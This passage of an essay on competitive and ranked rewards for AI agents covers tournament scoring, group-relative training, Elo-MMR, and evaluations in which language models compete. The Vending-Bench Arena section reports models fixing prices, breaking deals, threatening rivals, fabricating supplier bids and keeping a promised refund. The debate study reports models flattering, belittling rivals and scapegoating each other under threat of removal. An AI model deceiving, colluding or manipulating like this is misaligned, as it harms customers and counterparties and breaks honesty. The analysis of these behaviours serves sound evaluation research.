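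One remedy is to make the tournament difficult to reproduce. Another is to publish each entrant's score relative to the best in its group, but readers can sometimes use similar entries in both groups to recover the original comparison. Suppose an agent that always defects scores 40 below the red winner, and an identical agent scores 25 below the blue winner. A reader who assumes that the two agents earned about the same score can infer that the red winner beat the blue winner by about 15.

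The organiser could publish only the two orders, without scores. Readers then couldn't tell whether the second-placed strategy was nearly as good as the first or far behind. Oesterheld thinks this might also encourage gambling, since a close second earns less credit. He adds that in many cases it is reasonable to hope nobody will bother to publicise another ranking. That hope seems sensible for a small research contest, but it is less so when a company can advertise that its agent came first.

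### Comparing results that cannot affect each other

Comparing agents rewards harm only if the agents can affect one another's results. Oesterheld sees a similar idea in academic peer review, where a reviewer who has also submitted a paper may gain by marking down a competing one. The conference should therefore assign that reviewer papers that don't compete with their own. The conference still ranks the papers, but no reviewer can raise their own paper's rank by scoring dishonestly.

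The same principle applies to group-relative training of language models. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation, the model produces several separate answers to one question. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average (and often divides by the spread), then makes the above-average answers more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the first two earn +0.5 each. The answers compete in that each earns more when the others score lower. But the model writes each answer without access to the others, so the comparison does not reward harm, as with the separate attempts in *ArenaRL*.

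That protection depends on keeping the attempts separate. If they share a computer, one attempt could delete another's files or use up the processing time another needs. If a judge reads all the answers together, the model could claim in one answer that the rest are unreliable, without having read them. A designer can check for such effects by scoring an answer alone, then alongside the others. If adding or changing one answer changes the others' scores, the attempts are not independent.

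In multi-agent training, the program can start several copies of a match from the same position and compare A with itself across the copies rather than with its rivals in the match. Suppose A makes a different move in each of four copies of the example.

| A's move | Own score | Own score minus average | Placement prize | Prize minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | 23 | +2.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
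| Take 7 from B | 20 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Take 7 from C | 20 | −0.75 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Take 7 from D | 20 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |

When agents are rewarded for their own scores, only gathering earns more than average, while with placement prizes, only hitting C does. Comparing separate copies keeps the comparison from adding an incentive to harm rivals, but it can't remove one that is already in the reward.

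### What a multiplayer rating rewards

Ratings such as Elo summarise many results in one number, which is useful when raw scores from different events aren't comparable. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) describes Elo-MMR, a rating for contests with many players, such as online programming competitions. After each contest, the system estimates a player's performance as roughly the skill level at which their expected rank would equal their actual rank. The player's rating is a kind of average of their past performances that gives less weight to unusually good or bad days.

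The system uses only the order in which players finished, the ratings they started with and how certain those ratings are. In the version with logistic distributions, let *F* be the chance that a given rival performs below a certain level. If our player finished behind that rival, the rival contributes −*F* to the estimate. If our player finished ahead, the contribution is 1 − *F*. The estimated performance is the level at which all the contributions sum to zero, counting the player itself as both a win and a loss. Turning a loss into a win therefore adds exactly 1 to the sum, whether the rival is the favourite or the weakest player in the field. (The system gives more weight to rivals whose ratings are more certain.)

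This is close to placement reward with equal steps between prizes. Elo-MMR is meant for large fields, but four players can illustrate the arithmetic. If all four have equally certain ratings of 1500, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, their estimated performances are 1741 for first, 1570 for second, 1430 for third and 1259 for last. By hitting C, A moves from third to second and raises its estimated performance from 1430 to 1570.

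Ebtekar and Liu prove that Elo-MMR has "aligned incentives", which means that a player never raises its rating by finishing lower. Glicko-2 and the system used by the programming site TopCoder lack this property because they make larger changes to the ratings of inconsistent players. A player can lose on purpose to appear inconsistent, then win and gain more than it lost. Players of Pokémon Go discovered this exploit. The proof for Elo-MMR holds the other players' order fixed and doesn't cover how a player reaches its place, so it gives no protection against harm to rivals.

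An organiser could apply Elo-MMR to the separate rankings from a split pool. A's performance would then depend only on entrants it had not played in that event. But if the ratings appear on a single leaderboard, lowering C's rating can still move A up a place, as with any combined ranking. Each group should therefore have its own leaderboard for prizes.

### Language models competing to stay in business

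The best-known recent contest of this kind between language models is Vending-Bench Arena, run by the testing company Andon Labs. Each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year at the same location as its rivals, and the models can trade with and email one another. The instructions, as quoted on the wiki page *Andon Labs*, state that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others will be shut down. This amounts to a placement reward stated in words, though it doesn't specify how many agents will survive.

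Andon Labs ran the Arena on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as part of the outside testing for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to the wiki page, the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Andon Labs did not have access to the final model, which may behave better.

Later models behaved quite differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices with rivals and threatened a price war against one that undercut the agreement, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or use of supply leverage seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In five runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while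 GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10 on Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

In the contest reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reports 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus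 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, after fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Much of this behavior is also what we would expect from a model maximizing only its own profit, without any ranking. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest drink. If all three machines charge $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per drink sold in the whole market. By charging $2.14, Sol earns 64 cents on nearly every sale until the others respond. The ranking explains price-fixing even less well, because price-fixing raises rivals' profits too. Clearer evidence of the ranking's effect would be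 a model giving up its own profit to reduce a rival's, for example by selling below the $1.50 cost with no prospect of earning the money back, but none of the reported incidents clearly shows this.

There is no good unranked comparison either. In the single-machine version of Vending-Bench, the model was told to maximise its own bank balance, according to BusinessDay. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in this version Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, so dishonesty doesn't require a ranking. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* claims that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena, but gives no figures. Even if that is right, the Arena adds competitors and email as well as rank, and any of the three could be responsible.

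### A debate with and without a threat of removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates under competitive instructions with ordinary debates. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debated a question over several rounds, each reading everything the others had written so far. The competitive instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. They also told each model that its first priority was the task.

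Another language model rated the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work, and belittling of opponents. The over-competition score combines these ratings. Below, quality means accuracy for the search questions and factuality of claims for the other two tasks.

| Task | Over-competition, ordinary | Over-competition, competitive | Quality, ordinary | Quality, competitive |
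|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The competitive instructions made the models more combative on every task, and their answers got worse. The effect was much larger on tasks with no correct answer. The share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7% on the essays, but fell from 25.4% to 17.5% on the research questions.

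Adding a neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the over-competition score for the essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factuality from 0.26 to 0.36. But on the search questions, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge made the models converge too early. A judge biased towards particular models led to more flattery.

In another version, the models voted on whose proposal was worst, which gave them a direct way to harm a rival. As the rounds went on and models were eliminated, the voters increasingly marked others down to protect themselves. The votes still broadly matched the models' positions on a public leaderboard, so this scapegoating did not dominate the result.

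The experiment is good evidence that competitive instructions can change how language models treat each other. It is weaker evidence about rank itself, because the instructions changed several things at once. The phrase "zero-sum game" may encourage hostile language on its own, and so may the threat of removal. Only first place earned a reward. Belittling an opponent in a debate is also different from destroying a rival's points, especially when another language model decides what counts as belittling.

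A better test would keep the Arena's machines, competitors and email, and change only the instructions. One set of models would be told to maximise their own balances. A second would get the same goal and also learn that Andon Labs will publish the final order. A third would learn that only the most profitable will continue, and a fourth would get the same rule without any mention of shutdown. Each model could also give up some of its own balance to reduce a rival's. The test would need about 25 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 4 in 12 against 9 in 12.

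Asking the models why they behaved as they did is not a substitute. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result. o3 blamed the rules for its over-competitive behaviour 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42.1% and 1.8%.
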